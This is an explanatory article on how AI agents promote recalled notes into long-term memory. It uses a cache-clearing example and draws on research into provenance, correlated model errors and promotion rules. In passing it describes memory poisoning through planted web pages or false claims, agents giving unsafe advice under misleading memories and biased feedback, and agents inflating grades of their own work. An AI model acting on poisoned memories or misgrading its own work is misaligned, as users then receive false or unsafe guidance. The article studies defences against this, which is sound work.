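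The light and REM phases can give a small boost to notes they process repeatedly, so rereading a note can make it a stronger candidate for promotion.

According to OpenClaw's *Memory*, the reference for its memory commands, a candidate must by default have a score of at least 0.75, at least three recalls and at least three distinct queries. With a score of 0.84 and twelve recalls, the cache note passes if the agent found it through at least three different queries, such as "build failed", "package download error" and "release build broken".

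None of the six signals measures whether the note is true. A note with the opposite claim, that clearing the cache makes no difference, would score the same if the same searches found it equally well. Relevance, frequency and query diversity make up 0.69 of the weight, so a note with full marks on those three needs only 0.06 more to reach the score threshold. A note retrieved in the past few days gets that much from recency alone.

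The owner's remark about Fridays could have a perfect score and still not be promoted. If only one search retrieves it, it misses the minimums for both recalls and distinct queries, and by default dreaming considers candidates for no more than 30 days. The owner can avoid this by having the agent write the rule directly into MEMORY.md. Direct edits bypass the thresholds whether the note is true or false.

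A rule based on recalls also depends on a working search. If searches fail or keep missing a note, the note never reaches three distinct queries, so dreaming can't promote it, however well supported it is.

### What changed during 2026

OpenClaw revised its dreaming feature several times in 2026. *Dreaming (experimental)*, from April, describes an optional version that counted every search result as a recall. It scored memories on four signals, weighting frequency and relevance at 0.35 each and query diversity and recency at 0.15 each. Users could choose among three modes with different schedules and thresholds. To promote a memory, the least strict mode required a score of 0.75, three recalls and two distinct queries.

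With the same inputs as before, the cache note would have scored about 0.86 in April, enough to meet the score threshold in every mode. The two signals that OpenClaw added by June, consolidation and conceptual richness, lower the score by only 0.02 and matter less than the later changes to what dreaming accepts as a candidate.

| | April | June | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default setting | Off | Off | On |
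| Weighted signals | Four | Six | Six |
| Filter by origin | None described | None described | Removes candidates marked "untrusted" or "system" |
| Session transcripts | Not mentioned | Reads them after redacting private content | Reads them after removing recalled text |
| Changes to MEMORY.md | Adds entries at the end | Adds entries at the end | A language model chooses whether to add, merge or replace entries |

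The default thresholds matter because most people who use dreaming probably rely on them. In June, OpenClaw's *Memory configuration reference* described the three thresholds as internal behaviour, not settings for users to adjust. The November version still leaves them out of its list of user settings, although someone who runs a promotion by hand can override the thresholds.

The June version of OpenClaw's *Dreaming* measured query diversity by counting distinct combinations of query and day. The November version counts distinct queries from interactive use, so, as described, asking the same question on three different days no longer increases a note's query diversity.

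OpenClaw filters candidates by origin before the language model sees any of them. The filter removes untrusted material outright instead of lowering its score, so frequent recall can't make up for a bad source. When OpenClaw processes older sessions, it applies the same trust labels and leaves out tool output, web content and messages from anyone other than the owner. This would stop a planted web page and the contractor's false claim that the owner had lifted the freeze. It doesn't stop the cache note, because OpenClaw still accepts candidates from the agent itself.

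When the agent retrieves a note, the text becomes part of the session transcript, where dreaming could later read it as new information. OpenClaw now marks recalled text and removes it before dreaming reads the transcript. If the agent restates the cache note in its own words, that reply presumably carries no mark, so it could still enter as a new candidate.

In November's version, the language model chooses which entries in MEMORY.md to add, merge or replace, but it doesn't write their text. A separate program builds the file from the candidates' wording and gives each new entry a reference to its source. By default, the program rejects any rewrite that removes more than 25% of the existing entries, and it saves the previous version before making changes. These rules protect existing knowledge from a bad rewrite and make each change easier to inspect. For the cache note, though, the reference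 would lead to the line in the daily notes where the agent wrote it down, not to the build log.

In July, OpenClaw's *Dreaming* described an experiment that came closer to testing a note's content. In a "shadow trial", an agent compared an answer produced without a candidate memory to one produced with access to it. If the memory helped, its score rose slightly. If it made no difference, it was deferred, and if it did harm, it was rejected for that round of scoring. The trials produced reports for review and couldn't promote anything themselves, and the November version of the page no longer mentions them. They also measured usefulness rather than truth, so advice to clear the cache could easily look helpful if the next build happened to succeed.

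### A separate store for review

With Anthropic's dreaming feature for Claude Managed Agents, a customer selects an existing memory store and between 1 and 100 past sessions, according to Anthropic's *Dreams*. Claude reads them, merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds new insights. The feature doesn't use a published score or a minimum number of recalls.

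The result goes into a new store, and the original stays unchanged. The customer can inspect the new store, then attach it to future sessions or delete it. A reviewer can also read a transcript of the dreaming session to see what Claude read and wrote. OpenClaw, however, updates the file that the agent is already using, so people can check the overnight changes only after they take effect.

A separate store gives a reviewer time to catch a false entry, but only if someone reads the store. Even then, a reviewer who sees "builds fail unless the cache is cleared" in a list would have little reason to doubt it without checking Monday's session.

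Customers can also tell Claude what to look for. Anthropic's example instruction is "Focus on coding-style preferences; ignore one-off debugging notes." That would probably keep the cache note out of the new store, but Claude might also leave out the Friday freeze, since a rule about the release branch isn't a coding-style preference.

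## Why does frequent recall say so little about truth?

A recall count shows which notes an agent will probably need again. It is evidence that a note is true only if true notes reach that count more often than false ones do. The *likelihood ratio* measures the difference. For any signal, it is the probability of the signal when a record is true, divided by its probability when the record is false:

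$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{record true})}{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{record false})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the signal has no bearing on truth. Corroboration is evidence with a high ratio.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80% of an agent's candidate notes are true. A true note has a 30% chance of reaching three recalls, and a false note has a 27% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.27, or about 1.11. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives the odds that a note with three recalls is true:

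$$\frac{0.80}{0.20} \times \frac{0.30}{0.27} \approx 4.44$$

Odds of 4.44 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 82%, so three recalls raise the share of true notes by only two percentage points.

Out of 1,000 candidates, 240 true notes and 54 false ones would reach three recalls. Promoting them all would give a false-promotion rate of 18%, compared with 20% for picking notes at random, and would leave out 560 true notes. Lowering the false-promotion rate to 5% would require a signal that is 4.75 times as common among true notes as among false ones.

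Requiring more recalls doesn't solve the problem, because recalls of the same note aren't independent. The note's wording stays the same, so if it matches one question about failed builds, it will probably match the next. Three independent signals, each with a ratio of 1.11, would have a combined ratio of 1.37, but the ratios of repeated recalls can't be multiplied this way.

### What a search measures

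A search returns notes whose embeddings are close to the query's. For "why did the build fail?", it could return the cache note or a note with the opposite claim.

A false detail can have little effect on how similar two texts appear to an embedding model. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tested a model on original texts, each accompanied by a paraphrase that kept the facts and a near-copy that changed one. The model rated the near-copy as closer to the original in 99.58% of 8,327 tests. After training on examples of this kind, it still did so about 71% of the time.

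That test exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the false version keeps most of the original wording and the true one doesn't. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) examines this confusion between statements and their opposites. Reversing a statement may take one extra word, while restating it can replace nearly every word. In a simple comparison, reversing a statement changed its embedding less than restating it did in all 180 cases. When the comparison controlled for the difference in wording, reversing the statement changed the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Embeddings therefore register some changes in meaning, but a search can't rely on them to tell true notes from false ones.

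*Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) tested something closer to an agent searching its notes. It gave 12 embedding models factual questions with four possible answers and counted the answer closest to the question as the model's choice. The models typically chose correctly 25% to 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 60% to 70% for the language models they were built from. Correct answers were still closer to the questions on average than incorrect ones, and the difference was statistically significant. This fits a likelihood ratio slightly above 1, although multiple-choice answers aren't agent notes and the results don't give a value for the ratio.

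Some notes also come up often because they are hubs, the few items in a large collection whose embeddings lie close to those of very many queries. *HypRAG* (2026) measured this by running 6,980 queries on 100,000 passages and keeping the top ten results for each. With one embedding method, about 2,550 passages filled all 69,800 places, appearing an average of 27 times each, and the other 97.45% never appeared. At least 30% would have been absent under any method, because there were fewer places than passages.

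Hubs are a particular problem for rules that reward recall across different queries, as OpenClaw's query diversity signal does. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) warns that hubs can appear in the results of many unrelated queries and make generic information more likely to be retrieved. A note could therefore match many different tasks because it is vague.

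Liang and colleagues found that agents often write notes that are broader than the events justify, and broad wording may match more queries. This could even push the likelihood ratio below 1. If false notes in the earlier example reached three recalls 33% of the time instead of 27%, only 78% of the notes with three recalls would be true, so selecting notes by recall would be worse than picking them at random.

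### One observation, many records

Recall can also create new records that agree with the old one. With the cache note, this happens in four steps:

1. A build fails because of another brief network fault, and a search retrieves the note.
2. The agent clears the cache and runs the build again. It succeeds because the network has recovered.
3. The agent tells the user that the cache caused the failure, and the memory program saves this answer.
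4. When the next build fails, the search finds two records that blame the cache.

The agent wrote the second record after reading the first, so both depend on its guess on Monday. Neither record independently supports the other, even though the second looks like confirmation.

The table shows what happens to the note over four more failures if each search retrieves every matching record and the agent saves one new answer per failure.

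| Later failures | Records blaming the cache | Total recalls | Failed builds rerun with the cache in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

After four failures, the store holds five records, which have been recalled ten times in total. The last column stays at zero because the agent always clears the cache before trying again. A successful build is also almost as likely if the network was at fault as if the cache was, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

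Merging the five records into one would fix the record count but not the error. *KEEPER* (2026), which studies agents that repeatedly rewrite a text memory, uses the term "self-consistency bias" for incorrect claims that survive each rewrite because they were already in the previous version. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) asks whether memory systems distinguish "evidence from mere mention". A recall counter doesn't distinguish them, because it counts only mentions.

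Grading may not break the loop if the agent grades its own work. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) found that agents gave inflated scores to incorrect episodes and then relied on those episodes more.

### Errors that return in new rules

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied a longer version of this loop. They distinguish errors that spread because the agent keeps using a faulty rule from errors that the agent writes into a new rule. They call the second process "error reproduction". A faulty rule influences what the agent does, the log records those actions, and the agent later draws a new rule from the log. Deleting the original rule then leaves both the log and the new rule in place.

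The researchers compared four kinds of memory, using three language models on simulated household chores, online shopping and elementary science tasks. The first kind stored logs of earlier attempts and their outcomes, the second stored rules drawn from those logs, and the third stored both. The fourth, which they call "Anti-Persistence", stored only logs and outcomes. It could turn these into temporary guidance for a new task, but discarded the guidance afterwards. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks.

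Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task set, the final success rates were:

| Memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Rules only | 49% |
| Logs and rules | 49% |
| Logs only | 54% |
| Logs, with temporary guidance | 60% |

All four kinds of memory helped on average, so the paper's title refers to the effect of adding stored rules to logs. In seven of the nine combinations, agents with logs and rules did worse than agents with logs alone. Reproduced errors may not be the only reason. All the designs had the same limit on prompt length, so stored rules may also have left less room for useful logs.

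A second experiment tested storage more directly. The agents wrote guidance, used it for the current task, and then either kept it for later or discarded it. Discarding it gave better results in all four tests. On household chores, Llama 4 Scout succeeded 55% of the time when it discarded its guidance, 27% when it kept it, and 29% with no memory. In the other three tests, discarding the guidance improved results by 3 to 12 percentage points.

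The evidence that errors passed from old rules to new ones is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if the agent succeeded at least five percentage points less often on tasks where a search retrieved it. They then traced each new rule's ancestors, the rules that had been in the prompt when the agent produced the logs behind it. In most of the six settings they examined, new rules with at least one flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But a sound rule can be flagged if searches retrieve it mainly for hard tasks, and new rules drawn from those tasks would tend to be flagged too. Wang and colleagues also don't report the number of rules in each group, and they describe the result only as an association.

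Some faulty rules may do little immediate damage. When another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, attempted 30 tasks involving everyday apps, it succeeded on 23% with no rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with deliberately incorrect ones. It completed only about one task fewer with incorrect rules than with none, so a bad rule might not reduce an agent's success rate enough to be noticed.

Screening rules before storing them gave mixed results. On the shopping tasks, having GPT-5.5 assess each new rule raised the success rate of the rules-only memory from 39% to 46%. But when Wang and colleagues added the approved rules to the design that uses temporary guidance, its success rate fell from 56% to 44%.

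### Answers that become memories

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, errors had to pass through the agent's actions and a new round of rule writing before returning to memory. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a shorter loop, in which the agent's own answers go straight back into memory.

Xie and colleagues' benchmark has 108 cases in which a user asks for advice and 83 in which the agent carries out a task with tools. Each case begins with a memory that contains both correct and misleading entries. Some misleading entries appear to come from several sources that endorse the same bad advice, which the researchers call "consensus bias". In one example, a medical assistant stores a user's report that caffeine relieves headaches. After similar reports accumulate, it recommends an unsafe amount of coffee.

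Each case has three rounds with different requests that carry the same risk. After every round, the program adds the agent's response to the memory, where a search can find it in the next round. In half of the tests, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and criticises cautious answers. Another model, GPT-5.2, classifies each response as safe or unsafe.

The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses, averaged from the published results for nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

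| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, no feedback | 76 | 78 | 75 |
| Advice, biased feedback | 76 | 84 | 86 |
| Tool use, no feedback | 76 | 82 | 84 |
| Tool use, biased feedback | 75 | 86 | 90 |

(The paper's text gives two different combined averages: 75.2% for the second round without feedback and 71.6% for the first round with it. The results for individual models average about 80% and 75%.)

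Saving the agent's own answers did not by itself make its advice less safe over three rounds. Unsafe responses increased in the tool tasks, but Xie and colleagues also ran two of the models without memory and saw a similar increase, from 77–78% to 88–89%. The later requests were probably harder to handle safely.

Misleading memories clearly did harm in the first round, at least for advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe advice in 27% of cases without memory and 67% with it. By the third round, biased feedback had made unsafe responses about 10 percentage points more common for advice and 6 points more common for tool use than they were without feedback. The experiment therefore supports a loop in which agreeing records and misleading approval together reinforce an error, but it doesn't show that copying an answer into memory is enough to reinforce one. Three rounds may be too few to show a slow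 effect, though, and the rate had limited room to rise because three-quarters of responses were already unsafe in the first round.

### When repetition works as evidence

People also tend to believe what they have heard before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked participants to rate how likely statements were to be true, then asked again two and four weeks later with some statements repeated and others new. *That's just like, your opinion, man* recounts that participants rated repeated statements as more valid than new ones, whether they were true or false. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated a small effect of 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for signs of publication bias. The effect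 did not differ significantly between true statements (0.46) and false ones (0.33). It fell to 0.10 when participants judged whether a statement was true the first time they saw it, and repeated statements seemed less true than new ones when participants had received a cue that they were false. An agent's recall counter works differently from a person's sense of familiarity, but both can increase with repetition without new evidence.

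Relying on repetition can be reasonable. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* points out that people often choose trustworthy company and reliable news sources, so a statement they have come across before may well be more likely to be true. A similar argument applies to recall counts. Each time an agent uses a record, an error in it could come to light. A record that the agent has used in many different tasks without anyone needing to correct it has passed more of these tests than one it has never used.

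Suppose that each use of a false record has a probability *d* of leading to its correction or removal, and that true records always survive. If the uses are independent, the likelihood ratio for a record that survives *n* uses is

$$\mathrm{LR}(n) = \frac{1}{(1-d)^n}$$

Suppose 80% of the candidate memories are true, and *d* is the chance that using a false one exposes the error. If *d* is 50%, then 97% of the memories that survive three uses are true. If *d* is 5%, the figure is 82% after three uses and 88% after twelve. If *d* is zero, it stays at 80% however often the agent uses the memories.

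So a memory's survival is evidence of its truth only if the agent or someone else notices errors and the program records them against the memory that caused them. For *d* to be 5%, for example, a false memory might cause a visible problem in half of its uses, the agent might notice half of those problems, and the program might record a fifth of the ones the agent notices.

The value of *d* varies widely between records. If an agent wrongly notes that a user prefers month-first dates, the user will see the mistake in every report and will probably object, so a dozen uses without a complaint would be fairly strong evidence for the note. Using the cache note would almost never reveal an error in it, so the same recall count would be little evidence that it is true.

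*MemEvoBench* shows that agents can't be relied on to notice the errors themselves. Xie and colleagues gave agents a tool for correcting misleading memories, along with web search for the advice questions. In most cases this reduced unsafe responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of them in the first round of advice questions fell from 67% to 19%. But most models became less accurate at identifying misleading memories in later rounds. The biased feedback also shows how a record could survive because users like its results, even when those results are unsafe.

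Recording outcomes helps, but a program may still credit the wrong memory. *When to Forget* (2026) scored memories by whether an agent succeeded when it retrieved them. This method identified an outdated memory, whose score fell to 0.17 over 3,000 simulated tasks, while all the other types scored between 0.73 and 0.77. But a memory could earn a good score just by appearing alongside a useful one, which the paper calls the "hitchhiker" problem.

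Some scoring formulas still reward frequent use. Wang and colleagues implemented a version of an existing system, AutoRefine, to compare with their own designs. It multiplies a rule's success rate by the logarithm of one plus the number of times the agent has used the rule. A rule used 100 times with 50 successes scores about 2.3, while a rule used five times with five successes scores about 1.8. Giving less weight to a short record is reasonable, but here the formula ranks a rule with 50 failures above one with none.

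### Why failures need to be recorded

Science has a similar problem when researchers publish results that support a claim more often than results that contradict it. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model of how such a claim becomes an accepted fact. In the model, researchers test one claim repeatedly. Tests sometimes give the wrong answer, and some negative results go unpublished. Readers update their belief after each published result, using the same odds calculation as in the recall example, but they don't correct for the missing results.

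In the model, true claims nearly always became accepted facts. Whether false claims did depended largely on how often researchers published negative results. In one case, tests wrongly supported a false claim 5% of the time and failed to support a true one 40% of the time. False claims were likely to be accepted unless negative results were at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. With less accurate tests, that percentage had to be higher.

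Below that level, each new publication made readers more confident in a false claim on average, and demanding more evidence before accepting it gave little protection. When tests wrongly supported false claims 25% of the time, and negative results were less than about 30% as likely to be published as positive ones, a stricter standard increased the chance of accepting a false claim.

The model is about scientists, but an agent's memory could have the same bias. After a successful build, the agent may save a note that clearing the cache worked. If a build fails and then succeeds with the cache untouched, the agent may write nothing. Requiring more favourable notes for promotion wouldn't recover those missing cases.

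Nissen and colleagues also tested a version of the model in which negative results became easier to publish as a claim approached acceptance. In many of the cases they examined, far fewer false claims became accepted facts, even when few early negative results were published. A memory system could similarly look for contrary cases when a note is about to be promoted. For the cache note, it would rerun the next failed build with the cache in place and save the result either way. If the build succeeded, that one run would contradict the word "unless", however many times the agent had recalled the note.

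## When do several sources count as more than one?

After four more failed builds, the store holds five records that attribute the failures to the cache, and all five come from one guess the agent made. A program can't detect this by comparing the records' text alone; it also needs data on where each record came from.

### What provenance has to record

A program should save at least five things with every record:

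- The speaker or tool that produced it, such as the owner, the build server or the agent.
- The time, so that a later reader can tell which of two conflicting records is newer.
- The session, so that two notes from one afternoon don't look like two separate occasions.
- The prompt, meaning everything the model could read when it wrote the record. If the prompt contained the cache note, another record blaming the cache is hardly a fresh finding.
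- The parent records from which the agent derived it.

*MAP-Graph* (2026) describes a memory shared by several agents, in which each entry has an owner, references to its sources and parent memories, and an optional trust label. It points out that a score calculated from an entry's text alone can't show whether someone has revoked one of the entry's ancestors. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) calls memory provenance "underdeveloped" and recommends also recording how later tasks use an entry and whether newer evidence conflicts with it.

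The kind of origin matters too, because it limits what a record can establish.

| Origin | Example from the coding project | What it establishes without further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | The build server's log shows that Monday's first build failed and the second passed | These two runs had these results |
| User statement | The owner says the release branch is frozen on Fridays | The owner said so, and the owner is in a position to know |
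| Retrieved document | A web page recommends clearing the cache | The page recommends it |
| Agent's inference | "Builds fail unless the cache is cleared" | The agent drew this conclusion |

An agent can easily lose these differences when it rewrites information. If it reads the web page and saves "clearing the cache fixes failed builds", the record looks like an observation, though the agent has never seen this fix a build. The promotion rule has to account for the record's origin, because agents often ignore a source label once the record is in the prompt.

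### Keeping the source apart from the claim

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, built a system called MemIR that stores sources and claims as different types of entry. "Spans" are word-for-word passages from a conversation. "Cues" are names, dates and topics that help a search. "Claims" are statements that a language model writes from the passages, and only claims can serve as facts. Each cue or claim *x* must link to at least one span in the set *S*:

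$$\emptyset \neq \mathrm{sup}(x) \subseteq S$$

A search can return any type of entry. If it returns a span or cue, MemIR follows the links to the claims it belongs to, and drops the result if there are none. The answering model receives each claim with its passages and dates. In one example, a search returned both a plan for 3 p.m. and a later change to 4 p.m. MemIR used the later claim as the answer and kept the earlier one as history.

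On BEAM-100K, a benchmark of 400 questions about very long conversations, MemIR scored 48%, compared with 41% for the next-best system. It scored 32% on resolving contradictions, compared with 21%. On LoCoMo with GPT-4.1 mini, it did best on three of the four types of question, but on those that require combining several facts it scored 70%, compared with 75% for another system. Writing so many kinds of entry takes extra computation. These benchmarks grade answers, so they don't measure how many false claims MemIR stores. The cache note could satisfy the linking rule by pointing to Monday's log.

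Joshi (2026), in *Eywa*, goes a step further and checks each claim against its source. Eywa saves a user's message unchanged, with the speaker's role, the time and the session, before any model interprets it. A program then uses fixed rules to pick out exact details such as dates, amounts and version numbers. When a language model proposes a fact, it has to pass four checks:

1. Its wording overlaps enough with the source.
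2. Its exact details match those in the source.
3. Its subject appears in the source or among the people and things Eywa already knows.
4. It keeps any negation or doubt, so "probably frozen" can't become "frozen".

In an audit, these checks rejected 11 of 132 proposed facts, mostly for too little overlap or an invented detail. That count doesn't show how many of the other 121 were wrong. The checks also compare words more than meaning, so a general claim like "builds fail unless the cache is cleared" could pass because it shares most of its words with an account of what happened on Monday.

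Keeping the source also makes mistakes easier to trace. Eywa got 59 of the 500 questions in LongMemEval-S wrong. Joshi could attribute 27 of these errors to facts the search failed to retrieve, 12 to facts Eywa never extracted, and 12 to facts it found but dropped before building the prompt.

### Why copies are not votes

An agent creates copies whenever it saves its own restatement of a record. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, put an outdated answer into memory and compared what happened when the agent left it alone, retrieved it six times, or retrieved it six times and saved a new version each time. Retrieval alone barely changed the old answer's share of the search results. Saving new versions increased it sharply in all four memory systems, and those versions kept crowding the results through 30 later searches, even though the researchers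 had added a correction.

Their remedy gives each record a family ID, which a paraphrase inherits from its parent. Two differently worded summaries of one remark therefore share an ID, while statements made independently by two people get separate IDs even if they say the same thing. The program passes at most one record per family to the model, and none from a family that a verified correction has replaced. It also instructs the model to prefer verified facts. Accuracy on 190 questions rose from 83% to 92% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78% to 92% with Kimi K2.6. However, the verified correction was always the benchmark's correct answer, so the program never had to determine which record was true.

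Family IDs treat records as either copies or independent, but many sources are partly dependent. Two developers might diagnose a failure separately and still both be misled by the same error message. A formula that Leslie Kish published in 1965 for surveys covers such cases. If *n* sources are equally reliable and their errors have an average correlation of *r*, their effective number is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

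The formula comes from comparing the variances of two averages. If each source's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of *n* correlated errors has variance $\sigma^2[1 + (n-1)r]/n$, and the average of *m* independent errors has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number.

| Correlation between errors | Five sources are worth | Any number of sources is worth at most |
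|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For the five cache records, *r* is close to 1, because an error in Monday's guess makes all of them wrong. The correlation that matters is between errors, not between answers, because two excellent sources agree most of the time by both being right. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also notes that the formula strictly applies to raw errors only when every source's errors have the same variance, so the result is usually an approximation.

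A promotion rule needs odds rather than variances. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two checkers both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, it is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose each checker accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so one acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 9. If two checkers are independent, 81% of true claims and 1% of false ones pass both, and the ratio is 81. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.8 on true claims and on false ones, 88.2% of true claims and 8.2% of false ones pass both. The ratio is then only about 11, so the second acceptance multiplies the odds by about 1.2 instead of 9.

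### How often AI models make the same mistake

Several language models that confirm the same memory may count as far fewer independent sources, because they can make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged how one sentence relates to another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine together were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the figure above 2.6.

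A majority vote among the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. The correlation for an agent's notes today could be quite different, because these were difficult language judgments on which people often disagree, and the models are no longer the newest.

Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings. For the model whose ratings were most correlated, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

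Different models also tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one large set of benchmarks. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often.

Choosing models from different families makes their errors less correlated but doesn't help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false statements, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families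 did slightly worse. The models' error rates mattered more, so replacing a weak checker with a more accurate one may help more than choosing a less similar one.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. A program asks both models about a claim and its exact opposite. If both models accept both statements, they certainly share an error. But the check would miss a shared error if both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one.

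### Detecting copies without a record of copying

Database researchers faced the same problem on the web, where sites copy from one another without saying so. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) showed that shared mistakes can reveal copying. In its opening example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Only one source is right about everyone, and two others have copied from a third that contains errors. A majority vote gives the wrong employer for three of the five researchers. Discounting the copies corrects two of those answers, and giving more weight to accurate sources corrects the remaining one.

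Agreement on a true value is weak evidence of copying, because there is only one true value to agree on. Agreement on a false value is strong evidence, because independent sources could have made many different mistakes. Suppose two sources share $k_t$ true values and $k_f$ false ones, and differ on $k_d$. The odds that one copied from the other are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon+c\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{k_t} \left(\frac{cn+\varepsilon-c\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k_f} (1-c)^{k_d}$$

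Here $\alpha$ is the initial probability of copying, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate, *c* is the share of a copier's values that it copies, and *n* is the number of possible false values. Dong and colleagues set these to 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 100 in their main test. Each shared true value then multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared false value multiplies them by about 400, and each difference divides them by five. The odds start at 1 to 4, so ten shared true values raise them to about 1.5 to 1, while one shared false value raises them to about 100 to 1.

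The calculation requires knowing which values are false, which is what the vote is supposed to determine. The algorithm therefore estimates the true values, then the copying, and repeats both steps until the results settle. It still counts part of a suspected copier's vote, because that source may have found some values independently.

Dong and colleagues tested discounting copied claims on book listings from 877 online bookstores and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Simple voting gave the right authors for 71% of the books. Discounting copies raised this to 83%, and also considering each store's accuracy and the similarity of author lists raised it to 89%. Considering accuracy but ignoring copying gave only 79%. In a simulation with many copiers, that method did worse than simple voting, because sources that repeat one another's errors look accurate.

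An agent's memory rarely contains enough overlapping answers for this method. The five cache records all contain the same single claim, so comparing them can't show which source copied which. Language models also make the same mistakes without copying each other, and the formula would treat those shared mistakes as copying. The resulting discount would still be roughly right, since neither kind of agreement adds much evidence. But unlike a website that collects book listings, a memory program can record what the agent read at the time, so it doesn't have to guess later.

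### GovMem's promotion rule

Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, built a promotion rule around this idea. Their system, GovMem, handles a possible memory in four steps:

1. It groups similar observations into one candidate and keeps the provenance of each.
2. It estimates how much independent support the candidate has. Observations that share a prompt, tool, parent event or intermediate text don't count as separate votes.
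3. It searches for evidence against the candidate and checks where the claim applies, such as one project or one software version.
4. It verifies the candidate and decides to promote it, reject it or send it to a person.

In synthetic tests, Qi and colleagues mixed sound candidates with copied, outdated, malicious and overly broad ones. Promoting by raw frequency gave a false-promotion rate of 59.7%, and counting distinct sources did worse, at 62.5%. GovMem's rate was 4.0%, and it still promoted 96% of the sound candidates, with a review burden of 15%. The researchers acknowledge that they designed these tests around the signals GovMem uses.

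They then took 120 candidates from their own project's agent records and reports. People judged 67 of them safe to promote and 53 unsafe. The table compares six rules. Some of the counts and all of the likelihood ratios were calculated from the published rates.

| Rule | Promoted | False-promotion rate | Safe candidates promoted | Review burden | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw frequency | 120 | 44.2% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
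| Distinct sources | 110 | 40.0% | 98.5% | 0% | 1.2 |
| Source and scope | 105 | 37.1% | 98.5% | 4.2% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 9.7% | 97.0% | 37.5% | 7 |
| Review everything correlated | 61 | 3.3% | 88.1% | 49.2% | 23 |
| GovMem's dependency-aware rule | 31 | 3.2% | 44.8% | 69.2% | 24 |

Raw frequency promoted every candidate, safe or not, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. GovMem promoted 30 of the 67 safe candidates and one of the 53 others:

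$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{30/67}{1/53} \approx 24$$

With 67 safe candidates to 53 unsafe ones, a rule needs a ratio of about 15 to keep its false-promotion rate at 5%. Only the last two rules in the table reach that ratio.

The figure of 24 depends heavily on a single error, because a second false promotion would have cut it roughly in half. Qi and colleagues held back 35 of the 120 candidates while developing the rule. On those 35, the false-promotion rate was 11.1% (uncertainty interval 0% to 37.5%), which corresponds to one of nine promoted candidates. The ratio of 1 is also less informative than it looks, because the test didn't try a stricter frequency threshold.

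The labels may also favour GovMem. Reviewers could mark a candidate as safe only if its support was independent or someone had explicitly verified it. A rule that requires independent support will therefore agree with the reviewers partly because it shares their criterion. The ratio measures how well GovMem finds memories that meet the reviewers' careful standard, and some of the 53 candidates they marked unsafe may have been true.

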